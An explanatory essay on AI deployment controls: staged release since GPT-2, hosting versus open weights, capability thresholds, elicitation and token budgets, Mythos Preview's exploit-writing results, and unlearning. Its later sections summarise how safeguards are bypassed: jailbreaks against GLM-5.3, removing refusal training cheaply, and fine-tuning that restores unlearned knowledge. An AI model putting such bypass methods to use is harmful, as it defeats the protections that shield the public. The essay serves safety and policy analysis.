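# Whether deployment controls limit what AI systems can do

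## What are deployment controls, and what are they meant to limit?

A deployment control is any measure a developer uses to limit who can use a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model or what users can obtain from it. The bluntest is not releasing the model. Developers also vet customers, train models to refuse certain requests, filter answers and close the accounts of people who misuse them. They usually aim to keep dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, away from people who would do harm with them, while leaving the model's other abilities available to everyone. The public argument over these controls goes back to 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2. Developers still hold models back, as Anthropic recently did with Claude Mythos Preview.

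An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the model uses to calculate an output from each input. The weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy and large enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. They can also alter the model by training it a little further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. Control therefore depends largely on where the file is kept. With a hosted model, the file stays on the servers of the developer or a cloud company. Users send requests and get answers through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file.

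### Degrees of release

Developers have more than these two options. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release practices from 2018 to 2022 into six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | DeepMind's Gopher | Nothing to take back |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over months | GPT-2 | Only the stages still to come |
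| Hosted | A simple interface to the model | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Queries from other software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM | No |

Staged release differs from the other entries because it describes a timetable rather than a form of access. Stability AI tried to combine the two in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. It offered a hosted version first and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked twelve days after the hosted version launched.

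Solaiman argues that each step toward openness allows more outside scrutiny but reduces the developer's control. Researchers can examine a downloaded model far more thoroughly than a hosted one, but the developer can no longer track misuse, and users can disable the content filters. Steps toward closed release concentrate power in the few companies able to train such systems. Gated downloads, where the developer gives the file only to approved people, create some barrier, but Solaiman has doubts about them because researchers share things with colleagues and nobody can fully monitor that.

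Not everyone can use a published model. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) separates availability from accessibility. An open-weight model is of little use to someone without the computers or skill to run it, while a closed model with an easy interface can reach a mass audience, including bad actors. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), in July 2026, but it recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run them (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

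### Lending the tool and keeping the file

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the fullest case for hosting. A trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer who hosts the model can let people use it without giving them a copy. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purposes, and how much of its ability they can access. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to get around the use controls.

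Shevlane argues that developers cannot allow good uses and prevent bad ones by publishing only part of the information, because no level of technical know-how is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users cannot generate any text, harmless or offensive, unless they find replacement code online, and then they can generate both.

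### What the controls act on, and what a developer can undo

Some controls limit who can use a model. They include identity checks, customer tiers, and trusted access, which gives vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that is unavailable to the public. Safeguards limit what people with access can obtain. They include trained refusals, account bans, monitoring, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Users try to get around safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to provide what it should withhold. Weight security is separate from both and protects the file containing the model's weights from thieves and disloyal staff.

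*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, includes one more type, called capability limitation. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data or make a finished model unlearn it. These methods serve the same purpose as the other types, but they are deployment controls only in a loose sense because they change the model itself.

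A developer can revise almost any of these controls while it hosts the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can still do after release, which includes monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, cutting users off, updating safeguards, investigating abuse, and withdrawing the model. The host can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen. A developer that keeps a model closed can therefore still release the weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. Even a host cannot recall answers the model has already given, so banning an account does not remove attack code that its owner has saved.

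### Capability, accessible capability and substitutes

Arguments about model release often confuse three concepts. A model's *capability* is what it can do when someone seriously tries to get its best performance, whether or not anyone is allowed to try. Its *accessible capability* is the part of that capability a given user can get with the access they have. A *substitute* is another model or tool that gives the user the ability a restriction withholds.

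Take an invented example. Testers plant 100 security flaws in a body of software. A new hosted model, with good tools and plenty of computing time, finds 60 of them, and that is its capability. An ordinary customer, whose requests keep running into refusals, gets it to find 15. A vetted security firm, which has the model without those refusals, gets all 60. Meanwhile a free open-weight model finds 40 of the same 60, including the customer's 15. The restriction seems to keep 45 flaws from the ordinary customer, but the customer can download the free model, so it really keeps back 20. In symbols, if *C* is the model's capability, *A* what the user can access and *S* what the best substitute within reach can do, the restriction withholds

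*C* − max(*A*, *S*),

or nothing, if the substitute is the better model. A jailbreak that lifts the customer from 15 to 55 shrinks the amount withheld to 5. A better free model that finds all 60 shrinks it to zero, though the company has not touched its rules.

Real cases are less tidy than this sum. Two models may find different flaws, and a substitute for one step of a job may be useless for the next. Commey gives the example of a model that can replace another for discovering vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion by itself. The sum is still useful because a developer's release decision directly changes only *A* and leaves *C* unchanged. *S* depends largely on what others build and publish, and on the capability lag, the time a freely available model takes to reach the level of a leading closed one.

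### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and named fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It released a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It acknowledged at the time that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer organisations would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss the issues.

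The staged releases came later. In May OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters (reported at the time as 345 million) and explained that it would publish a family of models in order of size, using the intervals to study each one and watch what people did with it. Selected partners got the larger versions early. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August and the full model in November, which Commey counts as 264 days after the announcement.

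Other groups were quicker, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a model of the full size. Several were choosing not to publish. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his replication in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking with the company and others, according to a retrospective from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. According to the same account, many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's approach as a bid for publicity that also damaged scientific openness, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms.

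That restraint ended before the summer was over. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that two master's students with no previous experience in language modelling had trained a model of the full size, and they put the weights online. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model, and rebuilt the training set by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most standard datasets, their model predicted text about as well as the original. They argued that delaying release works only if a model is hard to replicate, which GPT-2 was not, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. In the example above, this means *S* had come close to *C* more than two months before OpenAI raised *A*.

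When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after nine months of staged release, it reported that readers in a Cornell University survey gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. The last stage therefore seemed to add little risk. OpenAI also reported that its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it acknowledged that motivated actors can replicate a language model even if its developer never releases it.

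The absence of observed misuse is hard to interpret. The staged release may have helped, the model may have been of little use to spammers, or the misuse may have gone unseen. The replications are firmer evidence. They show that the delay depended partly on voluntary restraint by a handful of research groups, and that the technical barrier was low even then. That barrier has since almost disappeared. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training a model of GPT-2's quality cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026.

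Shevlane does not count GPT-2's release as structured access. Withholding the larger versions was a crude control, because a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and users could freely modify the versions they had. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and offered access through an API.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

OpenAI improvised its rules for GPT-2 as it went, but since 2023 large developers have been writing theirs down in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. All twelve policies provide for deployment safeguards, and eleven provide for securing model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine state conditions under which the company would halt a deployment.

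A threshold policy identifies a way that a model could contribute to severe harm and defines the level of capability at which it could do so. Anthropic's policy, for instance, has a threshold for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as undergraduate science students, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests its models, trying to elicit their full capability to avoid underestimating them. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards against misuse and tighter security around its weights. In the Frontier Model Forum's description of the process, the developer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and decides whether to proceed. OpenAI's policy has two thresholds. "High" capability requires security controls during development and safeguards before deployment. "Critical"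 capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release anything.

The policies measure danger against different baselines, which matters if the effect of controls depends on what substitutes are available. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's free model from 2026 does not lower the bar for precaution. Meta assesses how far its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, wording that seems to let a company discount whatever people can already get elsewhere. Commey describes a capability threshold as "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", since two equally capable models can call for different release decisions if substitutes are plentiful for one and scarce for the other.

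### Containment or postponement

Threshold policies make most sense if the risk from AI is limited to what developers release. On that view, a model that nobody outside the company can reach adds no danger outside it, and a hosted model adds only the danger its safeguards fail to block. This holds only if the developer recognises a dangerous ability before release, the safeguards withstand attacks, the weights are not stolen or leaked, and the company's own use of the model is safe. Other developers must also not release models with the same ability soon afterwards.

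The opposing view, the postponement claim, is that withholding a model only delays when others get its abilities, because somebody else will train an equivalent model, steal the weights, or train a copy on the original's answers. GPT-2 is the usual example, and it favours the claim because two students replicated the model with only about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided. Commey makes the narrower and more defensible claim that withholding a model delays only those actors who have no other route to a comparable ability. A criminal group with no such route may wait years, while a well-funded state may hardly wait at all. Delay can still be useful if software companies use the months to repair flaws that the withheld model has found. The dispute therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with it, which researchers could in principle measure for each ability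 and each kind of actor.

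## Does the decision to release determine what a model can do?

Training determines most of what a model can do, and it ends before the developer decides on release. The weights are the same whether millions of customers use the model or no one does. A release decision changes who can send the model requests and which answers they get back. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

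A model's performance depends on elicitation as well as training. Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance from a model through prompting, tools, extra computation or a little further training. People keep finding better ways to do this long after the original training ends, so *C* in the earlier sum can rise even if the developer changes nothing.

### Getting more out of a finished model

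Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed the methods then known for improving a trained model and sorted them into five kinds. Users can prompt the model better, for instance by including solved examples. They can give it tools such as a web browser. They can write software around it that splits a job into steps, keeps notes and lets it try again after a failure. This software is called a scaffold, and a model that works this way is called an agent. Users can also have the model produce many answers and pick the best. Or they can fine-tune it on better data, which changes the weights, but only slightly and at little cost.

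Davidson and colleagues compared these methods by asking how much extra training would have given the same improvement. If a method makes a model trained with an amount of computing *T* perform as well as an unimproved model trained with a larger amount *T′*, the method's "compute-equivalent gain" is *T′*/*T*. A gain of 5 means that the method improved the test score as much as training with five times the computing would have.

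| Kind of method | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | About 10 times as much per answer |
| Tools | Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | More than 20 on some tests | About 0.1% of the original training, once |
| Agent software | A program that has the model try, review and retry its solutions | More than 10 on a coding test | About 80 times as much per answer |
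| Choosing among answers | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% of the original training, once, and 200 times as much per answer |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that models wrote and a computer checked | More than 22 on a coding test | About 0.04% of the original training, once |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took the results from other papers, where researchers had reason to pick tests on which their methods did well. A large gain can also mean only that bigger models were no better at that task. Combining several methods probably doesn't multiply their gains, since each leaves less for the next to improve.

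For release decisions, the cost of improving a model matters more than the exact size of the gains. Training GPT-4 took about $50 million of computing, which few organisations could afford. Fine-tuning a model typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Prompting and agent software needed no training. Many more people could therefore improve a leading model than could build one, as long as they had access to it.

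### Time horizons and token budgets

Much of the newer research measures a simpler method, letting the model work for longer. Evaluators count the work in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. An agent with a larger token budget can test more ideas, recover from more mistakes, or switch approaches.

Evaluators often express the result as a *time horizon*. They collect tasks, estimate how long each would take a human expert, and have the model attempt them all. Models usually fail more often as tasks get longer, so the evaluators fit a curve to the results and read off the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A simple version of the curve is

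*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert *t* hours, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls away. A three-hour horizon does not mean that the model runs for three hours; it may finish in minutes. Some evaluators ask for 80% success instead, which gives the same model a shorter horizon. If *k* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

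Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, applied this method to hacking. It used 291 tasks, and ten offensive-security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452*. With two million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours. With ten million, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, new models would take about ten months to match the gain that GPT-5.3 Codex got from the extra tokens.

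The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same effect at larger budgets. In its paper *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress also looked faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper for models from the past year, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

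A small token budget hides a model's ability to do the hardest tasks in particular, because they take the longest and use the most tokens. AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

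The horizons are less precise than they look. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Models also fail some tasks that people do quickly and complete others that people find hard. The comparison between budgets is more reliable than any single horizon because it uses the same model and tasks.

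Extra computation helps much more on some tasks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tests. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though they used only 12 of these and the gain varied widely between models. On questions about medical conversations, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added 0.3 points. Nearly doubling the budget also added only 0.3 points on one software engineering test, where evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. Agents can do this when hacking, so a test with a small budget is especially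 likely to underrate a model's hacking ability.

### Can developers see an ability coming?

Developers may be unable to predict a model's abilities before training ends, and so may not have the right controls ready. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On tasks that require such an ability, models do no better than guessing up to a certain size and then improve sharply.

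Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score the tests, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Many tests mark an answer as right or wrong, with no credit for coming close. When Schaeffer and colleagues used measures that give partial credit, such as the probability a model assigns to each correct piece of text, the same models improved smoothly.

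A test score can seem to jump suddenly even when the underlying skill grows steadily. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all ten of its parts are right. A model that gets each part right 60% of the time, independently of the others, passes 0.6^10 of the time, or less than 1%. At 80% per part it passes 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form, in which the test measures only the probability that the underlying score *Z* is greater than the pass mark *τ*.

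This explanation helps forecasters, who can look for an underlying measure that improves smoothly. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a dangerous task often succeeds only above some threshold. An attack that gets nine of its ten steps right may accomplish nothing, while the next model, only slightly better at each step, may break in. What an attacker can do could therefore jump suddenly even if the model's skill improved gradually.

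*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that partial-credit measures smooth out some jumps but not others. Chance may be one reason the others remain. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared small models of several sizes. The ten models at each size differed only in the random numbers at the start of their training. The same ability appeared at different points in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models.

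Forecasting a model's average performance is easier than forecasting when a particular ability will appear. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier work on 31 models and 12 sets of tests, in which models that made less error in predicting text scored higher, with a correlation of about −0.95 (−1 would be a perfect match). *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports some success at forecasting particular abilities in 466 training runs on small models. But forecasts tuned in one setting did not carry over to another, and one set of warning signs that had looked very strong failed when the researchers tested it on terms they had fixed beforehand. A developer can have a fair idea of how strong its next model will be overall and still not know whether it will be able to break into a web browser.

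### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Finding a vulnerability (a flaw in software that an attacker might use) is easy to confuse with writing an exploit (code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it should prevent). A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

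In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used Mythos Preview to rerun an experiment they had done with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the code in web pages, and had then tried to turn them into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in 29 more cases it gained control of the processor's registers, which is a large part of the way to a working exploit.

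In another test, the models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Anthropic graded the crashes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 got past tier 2 only once, reaching tier 3. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

These results took only modest elicitation. To search for new flaws, Carlini and colleagues put the model in an isolated computer with the program's source code and gave it a paragraph essentially asking it to find a security flaw. They ran many copies and pointed each at a different file. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a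 complete one by morning.

Anthropic says that it "did not explicitly train" the model to write exploits. It attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which it says also made the model better at repairing flaws. This is the developer's own account, and "explicitly" leaves room for indirect training, since learning to write and debug difficult code must exercise much of what an exploit writer needs. The account is still plausible, and it complicates release policy because a company that sets out only to build a better programmer may also build a better attacker, and can find out how much better only by testing the model.

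Later tests with other researchers' benchmarks also showed a large gap. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 old flaws in the JavaScript engine behind the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview got as far as running code of its choice with 21 of them. No other model did so with the same scaffold, the software around the model. One of them succeeded with two flaws inside a company's private scaffold, so the score depended partly on elicitation. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157 as intended within a two-hour limit, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

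An outside analysis, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen sets of security tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. That is a big step, though a much smaller one than the rise from 2 Firefox exploits to 181 suggests. The Firefox test counted only finished exploits, so a smaller improvement at each step could produce a large increase in the count. ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, shows that Opus 4.6 could already complete some of the intermediate steps. But that benchmark arrived only after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so it could not have served as a warning.

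Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had made a leap in finding flaws. Anthropic's partners reported far more flaws after April, but they were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Other companies were more impressed. The ability that appeared quickly seems to have been mainly turning flaws into attacks, which Cheng and colleagues say concerned them most in internal testing.

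### What a test before release can establish

When a model passes a test, its developer learns that it can do the task, but when it fails, the developer learns only that it did not do the task with those prompts, tools and budget. A test score is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability, which could be higher in several ways.

The token budget is the most measurable of these controls. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a danger threshold in a company's policy. In the data McFadyen and colleagues used, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's shorter hacking tasks.

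The agent software also affects what a model can do. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex, the model handled individual hacking techniques well but failed to combine them into a long operation. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* adds that other scaffolds and elicitation methods may be necessary to find the model's upper limit. Developers can't test a model with scaffolds that don't exist yet, which is why Davidson and colleagues wanted them to treat every measurement as a minimum.

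A test can also be too easy to show the limits of what a model can do. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks every time, even with a small budget. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and AISI could not tell how quickly the model's success rate would fall on longer tasks. Evaluators may also have an unfinished model. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, then a newer one that became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. According to Epoch AI, the early version was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at security work, which led some people to conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated.

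One objection to treating test scores as lower bounds is that a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. ExploitGym's standard setting disables some of the protections that real software has. In McFadyen and colleagues' main results, a model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, and in some runs it received immediate feedback on whether it had succeeded. A real attacker may get only one try and no such feedback. The score is therefore a lower bound on the model's skill at the test's own tasks, but it may be well above what the model would achieve against a defended company.

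Evaluators can narrow the gap by checking whether the score has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

*g* = (*y*(full) − *y*(half)) / log₁₀2.

Here *y* is the percentage of success and *g* estimates how many points another tenfold increase would add. The remaining growth counts as weak if *g* is below 1. A single attempt is affordable, since AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but repeating many tasks many times is expensive. A flat curve suggests that a further increase would add little, but it does not rule out improvement from a better scaffold.

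Developers can instead leave room for error. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level of ability the developer considers dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and a threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks. OpenAI also took a precaution with GPT-5.3 Codex, the model whose horizon more than tripled in Lyptus's test. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and applied the required safeguards, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

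### Why access still matters

A defender of release controls could accept all of this and still argue that an ability nobody can use does no harm. If a model can write browser exploits but outsiders can't access it, they can't use it to write any. The true size of *C* then matters little to the public, and a developer that is unsure of it can withhold the model. This is a good argument as long as outsiders can't access the model. It also means that underestimating a model is worse when the developer is about to release it than when the developer is about to withhold it, because only release exposes people to the part of its ability that the tests missed.

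Most users with access to a model will also never get its best performance. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at small budgets help show what people with few resources could do, while results at large budgets help show what well-funded people could do. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size requires twice as large a budget increase as the last. In one test outside security, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a piece of existing software. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, expects that the number of tokens a group can process will soon limit its hacking more than the number of hackers it employs.

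The cost of running a model would hold back a teenager much more than a criminal business. A thousand runs of the OpenBSD search cost less than $20,000, which is little to a group that steals millions. AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its simulated networks by up to 59%, and that this required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. Token prices also tend to fall, so an attack that is too expensive for most people this year may be affordable next year.

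Release also affects how much of a model's ability people discover. While a model is withheld, only the developer's staff and a few partners are trying to find out what it can do. Once it is public, thousands of people try new prompts and build new scaffolds, and some will get results the developer never saw in testing. A company hosting the model can watch for such results and tighten its controls. When the weights are downloadable, people can continue these experiments for years on their own computers, and the developer may learn of a new ability only after somebody has used it.

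## Can a dangerous ability be removed before release?

Publishing a model's weights leaves its developer with fewer safeguards, as AISI points out, and the main ones left are those trained into the weights. Some developers and researchers therefore try to remove dangerous abilities from a model before release. They aim to lower *C* in the earlier sum, because anyone with the hardware and skill to run a published model can raise *A* to *C*. Removal could also help with hosted models, because jailbreaking or stealing a model doesn't give anyone an ability the model lacks.

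### Refusing to help and being unable to help

Developers usually start with refusal training, which rewards a nearly finished model for declining harmful requests. This leaves in place most of the relevant chemistry or programming the model has already learned from its general training data. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI measured how little protection refusals provide. While the company was preparing to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, they produced a version that refused almost nothing and still did as well as the original on a test of difficult science questions.

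Some open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. In 2026, the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published in June, on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading closed models on such tasks.

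*CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports a more mixed result. CAISI gave the model 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. It never refused any of the ten tasks that asked for working exploits without stating a bad purpose. The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2 responds mainly to how a request is worded. CAISI treats its result as a lower bound on misuse, because it left the model's refusal training intact and people who run the weights themselves can remove it.

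Z.ai was more cautious with the next version, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra time doesn't seem to have helped much. In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against safeguarded Claude models (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and their comparison may partly reflect the extra protection that a host can put around a model. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200. That is a small sum for a criminal group, which would have to pay it only once.

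### Filtering, unlearning and tamper resistance

Filtering happens before training. The developer searches the training data for documents on a dangerous subject and removes them, so the model never learns what they contain.

Unlearning starts with a trained model and tries to take the knowledge out. One of the stronger methods is circuit breaking. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works from. The developer collects some texts on the dangerous subject and some harmless ones, then trains the model a little further. If *h*₀(*x*) stands for the activations that a text *x* produced before this training and *h*(*x*) for those it produces afterwards, the training aims for

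*h*(*x*) = *h*₀(*x*) for harmless texts, and cos(*h*(*x*), *h*₀(*x*)) = 0 for dangerous ones.

A cosine of zero means that the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. The information is then no longer in the directions that later layers were trained to use, and the model can no longer properly answer questions on the subject.

Tamper-resistance training goes a step further by preparing the model for people who will try to restore the ability. The developer simulates such an attempt, measures how much of the ability came back, adjusts the original weights so that less comes back next time, and repeats this many times. In general form, it looks for weights *θ* that minimise

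*L*(*θ*) + *λD*(*a*(*θ*)),

where *L* is the model's error on ordinary tasks, *a*(*θ*) is the model after the simulated tampering, *D* is how well that altered model does on dangerous tasks, and *λ* sets how much the developer cares about the second term.

Both unlearning and tamper-resistance training had a poor record until recently. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights, could consistently undo the existing techniques. It cites earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leave them in place underneath, so a little more fine-tuning brings them back. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it to their own work, and that standard tests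 often miss the change.

Newer methods last longer. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one for image generators in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. It withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images, while the model could still learn from harmless ones. But they call most current unlearning methods brittle.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had never learned something would be harder to corrupt than one that had been made to forget it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For all but one of the models, they removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data.

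The filter worked in two stages. A simple program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical words, and it cleared more than 90% of documents. A small classifier then checked which of the flagged documents were about the dangerous subject. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training did. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8% to 9% of the total and must have included a lot of harmless biology.

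The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Someone could have scored 46% by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not drop.

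They then tried to put the knowledge back, and did the same with an unfiltered model that had gone through circuit breaking.

| Test | Filtered model | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on texts about the removed subject | Still resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text | No change | Soon stopped working |
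| A passage containing the answer, supplied in the prompt | Model used it | Model largely failed to use it |
| Fine-tuning and a supplied passage together | Failed | Failed |

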